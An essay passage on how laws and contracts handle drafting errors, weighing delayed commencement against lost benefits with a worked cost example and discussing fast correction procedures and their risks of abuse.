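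Delayed commencement means that a law or contract takes effect some months after approval. In the meantime, the people it would affect have a reason to read it, and they are often better at finding problems than the approvers. State officials organized against the AI clause in the 40 days between the House and Senate votes. A delay is less useful for clauses that affect people without their knowledge, and it does nothing unless someone can fix the problems readers find. Even the payout clause, which no House member voted to keep, took about 12 weeks to repeal.

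Delaying a text to allow more review loses the good it would have done in the meantime. Suppose a law is worth $10 million a month and has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that would cost $500 million. If a six-month delay gives a 60% chance of finding and fixing the mistake, it saves $15 million on average and costs $60 million. Delaying the whole law would be a bad idea, but delaying only the new and untested sections might be worthwhile. Pandemic relief could hardly wait at all. People may also rush to act before a new rule starts, and a correction period in a contract gives the other side a chance to reopen the price.

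Some defects will get through review, so institutions also need quick ways to correct them. Courts have the simplest procedure. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can correct a clerical mistake in an order without an appeal. Congress usually has to pass a new law, and the minority can demand something in return, as Democrats did over the mistake about farm cooperatives. A legislature could create a fast procedure for fixing drafting errors, with no amendments and a short debate, for cases where leaders of both parties agree that the text doesn't say what legislators intended.

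Someone could use a quick correction procedure to change policy. One protection is to allow a correction only when it makes the law match an explanation published before the vote. The retail glitch would have qualified. But explanations would then matter more, and lobbyists would try to get favors into them, so somebody would have to review them too. Quick corrections also hurt people who relied on the original wording, and drafters may take less care if they expect to fix mistakes easily.
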